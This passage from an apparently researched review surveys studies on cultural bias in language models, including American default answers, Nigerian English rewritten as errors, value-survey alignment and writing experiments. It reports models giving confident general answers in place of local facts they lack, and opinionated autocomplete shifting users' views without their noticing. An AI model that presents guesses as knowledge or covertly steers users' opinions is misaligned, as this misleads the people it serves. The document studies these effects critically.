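| Added the American answer to a correct local one | 17.5% | A Korean asks for the country's phone code and gets those of Korea, the United States and Japan |
| Preferred the American option among several valid ones | 8.7% | "911" in reply to a Spanish question, which is right in Mexico and wrong in Spain |
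| Replaced the local answer with the American one | 6.5% | A French question about when "the constitution" was signed gets the American one of 1787 |
| Used the United States as a point of comparison | 1.4% | A Spanish question about verb forms gets a comparison with English |

The Korean user gets the code she needed, along with two she didn't. The French speaker gets a wrong answer, but that failure is by far the least common of the first three. The overall figure also rises when a model lists more countries, because a reply counts as American if the American answer appears anywhere in it. Models gave longer lists after post-training, and the more a model's lists grew, the more its American bias grew (a correlation of 0.95). The longer lists may reflect an effort to be helpful to everyone, but the United States appeared in them disproportionately often.

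Models make fewer mistakes when a question names the country. But *Location Not Found* found that, among models that got more than 70 percent of such questions right, the more accurate ones gave the American answer in a larger share of their mistakes.

### Knowing the country and not using it

In ordinary conversation, people give hints about where they live. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, wrote nearly 5,000 conversations with such hints for ten countries. A user might mention buying a thermometer from Fnac, a French retailer, and then ask what temperature a pictured thermometer shows. The useful reply is in Celsius, though for an American it would be in Fahrenheit.

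After one hint, the models could name the user's country about 80 percent of the time when asked, and after two they were almost always right. Their choice of units improved much more slowly. This gap closed when the prompt told a model to work out the user's background before answering. Miao and colleagues used small and medium-sized models to limit costs. Larger versions did better with this instruction, so the strongest models may have less trouble.

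When the conversation contained no hints, the models usually declined to guess the user's country. When they did guess, they mostly named the United States, and one Qwen model named it 94 percent of the time. Yet the same models gave temperatures and distances in metric units, which most Americans don't use, while Gemini gave all prices in dollars. "American by default" is therefore too simple a description, even for models that guess the user is American.

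Other tests have found a similar gap between the cultural facts models can recall and those they use without being asked. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models it examined performed more than 10 percent better when the prompt named the culture than when only the language suggested it. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) cites a study by Bhagat and colleagues in which models answered about 77 percent of factual questions on Indian culture correctly in English, but did not reliably use the same facts when they wrote stories. They answered about 60 percent correctly in Indian languages, so switching to the local language does not guarantee local content.

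### Why Japan comes up so often

When language models pick a country for themselves, the United States often does not come first, according to *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026). It should come first if the models' defaults only reflected American power. The researchers asked eight models 1,320 open questions in each of 24 languages. A typical question was what traditional dances exist "in region/place," followed by an instruction to be brief and choose the place.

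Between 43 and 78 percent of answers, depending on the model, referred to a country where the language of the question is official. Among answers that referred to other countries, Japan came up 13,261 times and the United States 9,518 times. Japan was ahead in five models, level in one and behind in two.

"Obsessed" is a strong word for this, since Japan accounts for about 5 percent of roughly 250,000 answers. The count also puts the United States at a disadvantage, because Fernandez de Landa and colleagues treated it as one of the English language's own countries and left it out of the count for English questions, where Japan collected 2,893 mentions. In the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, Japan's lead shrinks to 10,368 mentions against 8,782 for the United States. Each country leads in eleven of these languages, and most of Japan's remaining margin comes from Chinese and Russian.

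Even so, the result fits poorly with the view that models treat the West as the standard for everyone. The task may partly explain it. Choosing a place for a question about dances or daily meals calls for a good example, and Japan is a famous one. The questions about phone numbers and constitutions did not mention choosing, so the model had to assume a country without drawing attention to it. In Young's terms, the models may be treating the United States as the norm and Japan as the special case. On politics and history, Japan fell to third or fourth place.

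Fernandez de Landa and colleagues looked for the origin of the pattern by comparing models before and after post-training, in English only. Before post-training, the models' answers were spread fairly evenly across countries. Afterward they concentrated on the United States and Japan. In the OLMo models, whose developers release the intermediate versions, most of the change came during training on example conversations. OLMo-2 7B went from mentioning 102 countries to 151, but its evenness score, where 1 means every country gets an equal share, dropped from 0.84 to 0.63. Nobody has yet checked whether Japan is unusually common in the example conversations.

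Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found that questions in languages with little text online got the most local answers. In Assamese, 83 percent of references were to the language's own country, compared with 31 percent in English. Wang and colleagues' scores would suggest the opposite. But Fernandez de Landa and colleagues recorded only which place an answer mentioned, not whether the answer was accurate.

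### Local knowledge in Bengali

In *When English Rewrites Local Knowledge*, Hasan, Naswan and colleagues (2026) asked nine models 717 questions about Bengali history, religion, medicine, geography and arts, in both Bengali and English. The questions were drawn from books, encyclopedias, news and oral tradition. The prompt told the models to answer from the cultural context of a Bengali community, so the study doesn't test which culture they assume by default. It shows what a model does when it has been told which culture to use but lacks the particular fact.

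Weavers in the village of Jugihati make a special *gamcha*, a handmade towel, called "Buti gamcha." When asked for its name in one test question, GPT-5.4 answered "Jugihati gamcha," which is just the village's name plus the ordinary word for the towel. Hasan and colleagues count this as a globally dominant pattern overwriting local knowledge, but it could equally be a vague guess with nothing foreign about it.

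Their main measure is how often a model that could not correctly answer a question on a local or disputed matter gave a more common or general alternative instead of admitting that it did not know. Two other language models, one from OpenAI and one from the French company Mistral, judged the replies.

| Model | Bengali, OpenAI judge | English, OpenAI judge | Bengali, Mistral judge | English, Mistral judge |
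|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 43% | 52% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 61% | 57% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 62% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemma 4 | 34% | 77% | 65% | 86% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 71% | 79% | 80% |

The substitution rates are hard to trust. A Bengali speaker who judged the same Bengali replies from GPT-5.4 put the rate at 75 percent, more than three times the OpenAI judge's figure. The finding that substitution is more common in English than in Bengali is much more secure, because both judges found this for all nine models.

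Hasan and colleagues then supplied a passage containing the answer, and most of the English substitution rates rose. Claude's went from 62 to 79 percent under the OpenAI judge. The researchers infer that missing knowledge cannot be the whole problem. But the rate covers only questions the model still gets wrong, and the passage should reduce those. If a model misses 100 questions and substitutes on 60, the rate is 60 percent. If the passage leaves 20 misses with 16 substitutions, the rate is 80 percent, although the number of substitutions has fallen by almost three quarters.

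### Nigerian English and the correcting machine

A model can also impose a default on what people have already written. English is Nigeria's official language, and broadcasters there use a local variety with its own norms. A Nigerian newsreader may report that a governor "flagged off" a vaccination campaign, meaning he launched it.

In *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, Agbeleoba gave GPT-4 four news texts, each in a standard English version and a Nigerian one. GPT-4 consistently rewrote the Nigerian features toward foreign norms. It gave the Nigerian versions lower marks for professionalism and described local usages as informalities or errors. It also failed to recognize some culturally embedded names.

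The study is small, covering four texts and one aging model, and without the same test on, say, Indian or Scottish English, it is unclear how much of the penalty is specific to Nigerian English. The finding is still plausible, because American spellings outnumber British ones in every training collection that Nayeem and Rafiei checked. Nigerian newsrooms also use the English that GPT-4 marked as unprofessional.

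*Nigerian journalism at the crossroads* (2025), a commentary in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, complains that journalists who adopt AI tools let them dictate language norms, as though American English were the natural future. But Nigerian reporters in the study *‘AI Sometimes Lack Cultural Reality’* described correcting AI text that got local names, language and social meaning wrong, which they said made extra work.

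### Whether an answer in Arabic should be Arab

Wang and colleagues assume that a reply should fit the culture of the language of the question. This is a sensible first guess for public holidays. Most people who write in Arabic live in countries where it is an official language, and the Fourth of July is not a holiday in any of those countries.

Arabic is an official language in more than twenty countries. Egypt celebrates the revolution of 1952 on July 23, and Morocco marks the king's accession on July 30. A list of holidays that is correct for all Arabs would include little beyond the two Eids, so to list ten, a model must pick a country or mix several. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one language can serve many cultures, and left Spanish, French and Portuguese out of their value surveys for that reason. But they kept Arabic and English, which also serve many cultures.

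When models do adapt to a language, they favor its larger or richer countries. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that answers in French overrepresented France and underrepresented Haiti, Congo and Mali, while answers in Spanish favored Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over Bolivia and Honduras. For a user in Mali, an answer about French holidays is hardly better than one about American holidays. Inferring culture from language alone would therefore shift some of the dominance from the United States to France, and it would not help Nigerians or South Africans who write in English.

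The rule would also misjudge some people, such as an Arabic-speaking Christian, a Moroccan raised in Belgium, or a student of Arabic in Seoul. Miao and colleagues warn that adapting too eagerly to a user's supposed culture can reinforce stereotypes and ignore people who belong to two cultures. They chose to test units of measurement because a country's units are standardized and cause little offense. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* adds that answers that fit a culture more accurately are also less varied, so every Arabic speaker who asks for ten songs might get the same ten.

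The right default therefore depends on the kind of question. When the answer depends on a country's law or custom, a model can briefly state which country it has assumed so that the user can correct it. For questions of taste, people probably want a list that mixes local and foreign items more than one that scores 0 or 10.

Cultural prompting already lets anyone get a local answer by asking for one, but some users have to ask more often than others. An American who asks for the emergency number gets 911 without saying where she is, while a user in Madrid may have to say he is in Spain.

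## Value surveys put to language models

The World Values Survey has recorded how people in most countries answer questions about God, abortion and respect for authority. Unlike questions about public holidays, these have no right answer for each country, so researchers put them to language models and measure cultural alignment, meaning how closely a model's answers match those of a given population.

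### Putting a model on the map

Most of these tests reuse the Inglehart-Welzel map and its ten questions. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) developed a procedure in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* that others have since copied. They later updated the paper to include OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

Researchers tell the model to answer as "an average human being," give it a survey question with the permitted answers, and ask for only the answer. For happiness, the model must pick a number from 1 (very happy) to 4 (not at all happy). They ask each question ten times, with small changes to the instruction, such as replacing "average human being" with "typical person" or "world citizen."

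They then express each answer as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average. If people average 2 on the happiness question with a standard deviation of 0.7, a model that answers 1 scores (1 − 2) / 0.7, or about −1.4. Each question counts toward the two axes with weights that come from the human data. Adding up the weighted scores gives a total for each axis, and a fixed formula turns the totals into a position:

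x = 1.81 · (first total) + 0.38

y = 1.61 · (second total) − 0.01

A first total of 1.6 puts the model at about 3.3 on the horizontal axis. Positions further right mean more weight on self-expression, and positions further up mean more secular values. The cultural distance between a model *m* and a country *c* is the length of the straight line between them:

d = √((xₘ − x꜀)² + (yₘ − y꜀)²)

A model at (3.3, 0.5) is 2.4 units to the right of a country at (0.9, −0.5) and 1 unit above it, so the distance is 2.6.

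A country's point averages the answers of many people who disagree with one another, while a model's point averages ten answers to nearly the same instruction. A short distance between the two points therefore does not show that the model reproduces the disagreement within the country.

### The early results

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared language models with people on psychological measures and found that the models were outliers. On tests of thinking style, the models most resembled people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. The further a population was from those societies, the less the models resembled it (r = −0.70). This distance accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance.

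Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models on the map with 107 countries and territories. Jordan was furthest from each of the four newer models.

| Model | Nearest on the map | Distance | Distance to Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden | 0.24 | 5.14 |
| GPT-4 | Australia, Iceland and New Zealand | 0.9 to 1.0 | 4.19 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands | 0.21 | 4.34 |
| GPT-4o | Finland | 0.20 | 4.10 |

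All five models leaned strongly toward self-expression. They varied more on the other axis, where GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the global average and GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular. Tao and colleagues thought the shared lean might come from the English prompts, the training text or the values of OpenAI's staff, but they could not separate these causes.

### Telling a model which country to answer for

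Tao and colleagues then tried cultural prompting, which meant telling the model to answer as an average person born and living in a given country. GPT-4o's average distance from the countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57. It moved closer to 71 percent of them, and GPT-4-turbo moved closer to 81 percent. GPT-4o's distance fell most for Jordan, from 4.10 to 0.36.

Naming the country instead increased GPT-4o's distance from Finland, from 0.20 to 2.43, and its distance from Switzerland and Luxembourg also rose a lot. This is partly because the model started so close to Finland that it had little room to improve. But 2.43 is a large error, and a Finnish user who followed the advice to name her country would have got answers less like those of other Finns.

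In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on five open-weight models and tried to improve the instruction automatically. A second language model proposed rewrites, and a program kept the one that brought the answers closest to the human positions for 80 percent of the countries. The researchers then tested that rewrite on the remaining 20 percent, rotating the groups so that every country was used for testing. The table gives the average distance between the models' answers and a country's human position, using the best of the four optimization methods.

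| Model | No country named | "You are a citizen of" a country | Optimized instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Naming the country helped every model, and optimizing the instruction helped four of them further. When a small model proposed the rewrites, the gains mostly shrank or disappeared. The test also used new countries but the same ten questions, so the optimized instruction may help with little beyond this questionnaire. Eren and colleagues accept that a shorter distance on the map does not necessarily mean better behavior in a long conversation or a policy summary.

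The newest models in these comparisons did less well on a different questionnaire. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models the 24-question survey behind Hofstede's index of national values, which scores six dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. They added up the differences between a model's scores and a country's on all six dimensions for China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. A total of 60 means an average gap of 10 points per dimension.

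| Model | Nearest country by default | Told to be French: distance to France | Told to be French: distance to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | United States (52) | 209 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | United States (87) | 159 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | United States (97) | 199 | 143 |
| GPT-4.1 | United States (108) | 214 | 135 |
| Claude Opus 4 | United States (114) | 178 | 105 |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | Iran (68) | 189 | 163 |
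| GPT-4 | Iran (89) | 129 | 96 |
| Mistral Large | None close | 212 | 132 |

Prompting moved seven of the eight models closer to the six target countries overall. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance fell about 24 percent, from 1,037 to 792. Llama 3.1 moved away from the target in five of six cases. Its default answers were only 82 points from France, and telling it to be French more than doubled the distance.

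The French results suggest that models give a generic Westerner's answers when asked for a French person's, and that these answers are closer to an American's. But the comparison included only six countries, so a model that would have been nearest to Denmark or Australia could easily count as American. Luther and Brown also added a constant to each dimension to center its range on 50. A different constant would shift every model's score and might change which country came nearest.

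### Countries that come out too alike

A model's answers can move toward a country's and still miss most of what makes that country different. According to *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), the scores models give different countries cluster near the middle of almost every scale, far from the survey data. If two countries score 20 and 80 and a model gives them 45 and 55, each score is off by 25 points, but the gap between the countries shrinks from 60 points to 10. Luther and Brown similarly found that the average answer to 10 of their 24 questions hardly varied across models or countries, so one or two questions per dimension produced most of the differences in scores.

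Changing the language does not reliably restore the differences between countries. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one model's moral judgments in several languages with survey data. The judgments varied with the language but did not preserve the moral differences between countries, and they matched WEIRD countries best.

Models can also understate the disagreement within a country. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) studies this with cultural consensus theory, a method anthropologists use when nobody knows the right answers in advance. The method infers a shared set of answers from the agreement among respondents, giving more weight to those who agree with the rest. It also estimates how much of the variation in the answers one shared pattern explains.

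Ten models were asked to answer World Values Survey questions on twelve subjects for each of ten countries, with six versions of the prompt. On corruption, the models' consensus matched the human one on at least 80 percent of the questions, but the models disagreed with one another less than people did: one pattern explained 12 to 23 percentage points more of the variation among models than among people. On science and technology, the models also agreed with one another more than people did, but their consensus matched the human one on fewer than half the questions. On happiness and well-being, the models mostly agreed less than people did, and much less in countries with little ethnic diversity, such as Japan.

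The sixty sets of answers are not independent, because five of the ten models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and two more are versions of Llama. Some agreement is therefore to be expected. This makes the excess agreement on corruption less surprising, but it does not explain why the shared answers about science are wrong.

Matching a country's majority opinion is not always desirable, either. *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, by Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, scored five models on closeness to WEIRD countries' values and on conflict with human rights principles. According to Eren and colleagues' summary, models further from WEIRD populations gave more culturally varied answers, but those answers were more likely to conflict with human rights. For example, a model that perfectly matched Jordanian opinion on homosexuality would represent Jordan more accurately but give worse advice to a gay Jordanian.

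### Whether the maker's country matters

Luther and Brown's test suggests that models do not necessarily take on the values of the country that built them. The default answers of DeepSeek's Chinese models were on average more than 40 points per dimension away from China and less than 20 away from the United States. *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite for Baidu's ERNIE, but its description of the method mentions ERNIE only as an example of the kind of Chinese model chosen, so it is unclear which model was tested.

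Questions about political figures produce different results. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically important people, in up to six languages. The request did not mention opinions. The study then showed each model its own description in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive."

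The answers varied with the language and the developer's region. Compared with Chinese models writing in Chinese, American models writing in English were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and less favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Answers from Arab countries' models differed most from the rest.

Models from the same country also differed widely. Google's Gemini favored figures associated with minority rights, equality and the environment, while xAI's Grok favored those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's to Gemini. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was more favorable toward Europe and the United States than Baidu's model, perhaps because Alibaba sells worldwide and Baidu mainly in China.

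Because each model scored its own descriptions, differences in scores may partly reflect how strictly each model scores. Buyl and colleagues also lacked the training information needed to find the causes. Their results plausibly differ from the survey results because the surveys of DeepSeek and Qwen used English, and because a Chinese company has much more reason to control its model's answers about Hong Kong than its answers about its own happiness. The maker's country may matter most on questions where its government cares about the answer.

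### What happens when the wording changes

A person who thinks abortion is wrong will usually say so whether the options run from "agree" to "disagree" or the other way round, but language models answer less consistently. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time 180 survey questions, reversed the order of the options, and switched between asking for a number and asking for the words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data.

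The researchers also tested values indirectly by having models compare pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist against collectivist. Asking a model to explain itself before rating the letters could change its preferences a great deal, especially between long-term and short-term outlooks. Cultural prompting, in which a model is told to answer as, for example, a Japanese person, also failed. Even with an optimized prompt, models were on average nearly twice as far from human populations as those populations were from one another.

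Forcing a model to choose between answers can create an opinion. An earlier study by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues also got a ranking of countries when they offered four options, none of them neutral. When they added "no preference," GPT-4o chose it every time.

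Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, studied this problem using the Political Compass Test, a popular quiz of 62 propositions with no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier studies they found had instructed models to pick a side. Without that instruction, many models hardly ever did. In a sample of the invalid answers, 95 percent stressed that the model could not have an opinion and 63 percent argued both sides. GPT-4 still refused almost every time when, to make it comply, the researchers added that the user would otherwise lose their job, or that the user's grandmother would die.

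Minor changes of wording shifted the answers of the models that did comply. Asking how Mistral "perceives" each proposition, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its position by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. When the researchers asked for a blog post or an opinion piece instead of a multiple-choice answer, GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Röttger and colleagues thought other quizzes had even weaker foundations, including the Political Coordinates Test, which several other studies had used.

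Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured this problem for the cultural map using 12 models and ten questions. In 49 of 117 cases (42 percent), the combined variation from repeating and rewording a question was larger than the differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. A friendly or combative tone moved one Mistral model by up to 2.4 units, about as far as GPT-4o is from the average country.

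Two models received no position because they refused to answer some of the questions. Llama 3.1 (8B) always refused those on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. Developers train models to be careful on the questions that separate countries most, so these refusals remove the most informative data.

### Whether language stands for culture

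Many tests treat the language of a question as a sign of the user's country. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) examined whether models that are better at a language also reflect its speakers' values better. They asked models, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, and compared the share in favor with results from the World Values Survey.

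For Google's Gemma models, language skill and alignment rose together. For OpenAI's models, the two rose together only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models were less aligned. Five of the six models were closer to American opinion than to Dutch opinion when they wrote in Dutch. Three leaned toward American opinion in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. A model's self-consistency predicted its alignment better than its language skill did.

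The best alignment scores were only about 0.4, where 1 would be a perfect match. The countries' opinions mostly correlate with one another at 0.7 to 0.95, so calling a model "more American than Dutch" depends on fairly small differences. The Portuguese result is still good evidence that the American lean varies by language.

### What survives the criticism

The reliability studies cast more doubt on the models' exact positions than on their general lean. Mistral's and GPT-3.5's positions on the Political Compass varied but stayed in its left-libertarian quarter. Every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, including Chinese ones, fell in the self-expression half of the map.

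Their noise ratio divides by the differences between models, so it would be high if all twelve gave nearly the same answers, even if every one of them was plainly far from Jordan. The ratio therefore shows that researchers often cannot tell two models apart, not that they cannot tell the models from Jordanians. Adding the two kinds of noise is also a cautious choice. If each is 0.6 of the spread between models, the sum is 1.2, but the usual formula for independent errors gives about 0.85, and fewer cases would have failed with it.

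Nguyen and Ahmad attribute the shared lean more to the test than to the training text, because everyone has used the same ten questions in English. This is a fair warning about the replications, since Eren and colleagues repeated Tao's method and would have repeated its faults. It explains less of Rystrøm's results, because that study used other languages and a different kind of question and still found a lean toward American opinion in Dutch.

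Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers announce their methods in advance and try to disprove their own results, but do not claim that such tests are worthless. Röttger and colleagues recommend making claims about particular uses, such as what a model writes when asked for an opinion piece, instead of about what it believes. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a related approach, using scenarios because a direct question about values can trigger a model's safety training and hide the answer it would otherwise give. It also tries to change models' values by adjusting their internal signals while they answer, and finds the values too entangled to adjust one at a time.

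### Whether the lean is American

None of the four OpenAI models in Tao and colleagues' table was nearest the United States, and GPT-4o was nearest Finland. In Luther and Brown's test, the United States was nearest for most models, but Finland was not among the countries compared.

On some questions, models have given more extreme answers than the average of any country's public. In Nguyen and Ahmad's test, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral and Microsoft's small Phi-3 all rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10 every time. A country could average 10 only if everyone in it gave that answer. Canada's latest average in Jackson and Medvedev's data was 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

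Models more likely resemble one section of American society. Nguyen and Ahmad cite an earlier study by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, which found that models' opinions disproportionately reflect those of left-leaning, educated and wealthy people. A secular professional in Boston may give much the same ten answers as an average Finn, so a position on the map can't distinguish the two.

"American" therefore describes the companies, much of the training text and the emergency number a model gives by default, but it is a poor description of the model's values. A churchgoing Texan who disapproves of abortion may find a model's default answers nearly as foreign as a Jordanian does. Her case fits Young's account of dominance within a country better than Schiller's account of one country dominating another.

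## Experiments and usage data on people who write with AI

A model's default answers can influence a culture only if people adopt them. Researchers have run experiments in which people write with a model's help, usually in a single sitting. They have also searched large collections of text and speech for changes since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Four short essays by Indians and Americans

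Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant had lived in only one country. They each wrote four texts in English of at least 50 words: one each on a favorite food, a favorite public figure, and a favorite festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers expected the first three to bring out visible parts of a culture and the email its unstated values.

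The researchers randomly assigned 36 Indians and 29 Americans to receive suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other participants wrote without them. When a writer paused, up to ten suggested words appeared in gray, and the writer could press Tab to accept them or keep typing. The researchers did not instruct the model to favor any country, but its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a food and Christmas for a festival.

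The suggestions cut the time per text from 278 seconds to 180 for Indians and from 232 to 161 for Americans. Indians also relied on them more, with the model supplying 53 percent of the characters in their finished texts, compared with 42 percent for Americans.

Agarwal and colleagues used a program to turn each essay into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning and style. They then compared every Indian's essay with every American's on the same topic. Two essays score 1 if their lists point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers also trained a classifier on some of the essays to guess whether an Indian or an American had written the rest.

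| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American essays | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Classifier's accuracy, all essays | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Classifier's accuracy, emails only | 82.9% | 60% |
| Accuracy of always guessing the larger group | about 55% | about 55% |

The email result is the most striking because an email about leave need not mention anything Indian or American. The classifier could usually tell the two groups apart when they wrote without AI suggestions, but it did little better than guessing when they used them. Indian writers' grammatical errors did not fall significantly, so grammar correction is unlikely to explain the change.

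Neither measure shows which group changed, since the two would also become more alike if both accepted the same stock phrases. To find out, Agarwal and colleagues compared essays from one group using AI with essays from the other group writing alone. Suggestions moved Indians toward the Americans' unaided writing by a Cohen's *d* of 0.22 and Americans toward the Indians' by 0.12, where *d* is the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. Both effects are small. With a *d* of 0.22, a random pair of Indian and American essays in which only the Indian writer used AI would be more alike than a random pair in which neither writer did about 56 percent of the time. When only the American writer used AI, the figure is 53 percent.

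The Indian group's heavier use explains part of this gap. If each group had shifted in proportion to the text it accepted, an American shift of 0.12 would imply an Indian shift of about 0.15. The rest is consistent with the model leaning American, but the researchers did not test whether the gap could be due to chance.

The essays also differed in ways the statistics don't capture. An Indian participant writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, lighting earthen lamps and honoring cows. Another, who used AI suggestions, wrote of lights, sweets, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth." An essay on biryani written without AI gave the Malabar recipe with nutmeg, while an assisted one praised its "rich flavors and spices." The assisted versions contain nothing false, but someone with only a visitor's knowledge of India could have written most of them.

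Participants changed what they wrote about less than how they wrote it. No Indian participant kept the first celebrity the model suggested. Sushi appeared in three Indian essays written with AI and none written without it, while mentions of Christmas rose from 3 of 24 (13%) without AI to 5 of 36 (14%) with it. Mentions of Indian public figures fell from 13 of 24 (54%) to 16 of 36 (44%), which could easily be due to chance. Indian essays written with AI also used a wider range of words than unaided ones, matching the range in the Americans' essays. Writing from different countries can therefore become more alike while the vocabulary of each text becomes more varied.

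### How much the experiment can support

The significance tests make these results look stronger than they are. Pairing 24 Indians with 29 Americans on four topics gives 2,784 pairs without AI, and the groups with AI give another 4,176. Agarwal and colleagues tested the rise in similarity as if these were 6,960 independent observations. They got a *t*-value of 17.9, when about 2 is usually enough to call a result statistically significant.

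But the pairs come from only 118 people. An Indian participant who writes about an unusual dish appears in 29 pairs on that topic and lowers the similarity in all of them. With 118 independent observations, an effect of the same size (*d* = 0.44) would give a *t*-value of about 2.4. The correct *t*-value probably lies between the two, so the rise is likely to be real. But by the same rough count, both directional results fall well short of the significance threshold. A better test would randomly reassign people, along with all their essays, to the two conditions and measure how often a rise this large occurred by chance.

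The sample was also unusual, since about 85 percent of the Indian participants had a university degree, and people who do paid tasks on an English-language website may know American culture better than most Indians do. This could make the effect smaller than it would be elsewhere, or larger if people writing in a second language accept more suggestions, whatever culture the suggestions come from.

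Participants wrote in only one session and did not return to write without help, so the experiment shows that the suggestions changed the texts but not whether they changed the writers. It also did not include a model that leaned toward India, so it cannot separate the effect of an American model from the effect of giving everyone the same AI assistance.

### Emails in Japanese and English

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked Japanese and American employees to write three emails to a boss in their own language, asking a favor, disagreeing, or refusing a task. Participants wrote the first email alone. For the other two, they could click a button to get a complete AI draft, which was direct for one email and indirect and apologetic for the other.

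The researchers stated their hypotheses in advance and analyzed data from 175 people. They scored each email by counting hedges, apologies, polite request forms and similar markers per 100 words. Without AI, the Japanese emails scored higher. The table shows how much each group's score then changed from its first email.

| Writers | With the direct draft | With the apologetic draft |
|---|---|---|
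| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| Americans | −0.53 | +4.90 |

The apologetic draft changed Americans' emails more than the direct draft changed Japanese participants' emails. Both groups shifted toward the draft they were shown, so a Japanese-style assistant could make American emails more Japanese. This weakens the idea that people from less powerful countries are especially easy to sway, but not the claim about power, because the companies that build the assistants decide which drafts people see.

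The size of the shifts is less informative. On average, between 87 and 95 percent of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so the scores largely reflect the drafts. A draft in the writer's own style is also close to what they would have written anyway, so it can shift their writing only a little. Sakai and colleagues chose the drafts for maximum contrast, so the experiment does not show how an ordinary assistant would change an ordinary email. In their preliminary tests, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all wrote markedly more indirectly when the request was in Japanese, which suggests that the effect would often be milder.

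### Whether suggestions change opinions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether a writing assistant can change people's views as well as their wording. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set to argue one side. These participants' posts leaned toward the assistant's side, and so did their answers to an attitude survey afterward.

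*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools, some with AI suggestions that favored it. The opinions of those who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's on a five-point scale than the opinions of people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggested words. A third group, which read the same arguments as a list before writing, shifted less.

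In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions and, weeks later, wrote about the death penalty, voting by felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of those who wrote with the assistant again moved toward its position, while the views of those who wrote alone did not. Warning the assistant's users about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced."

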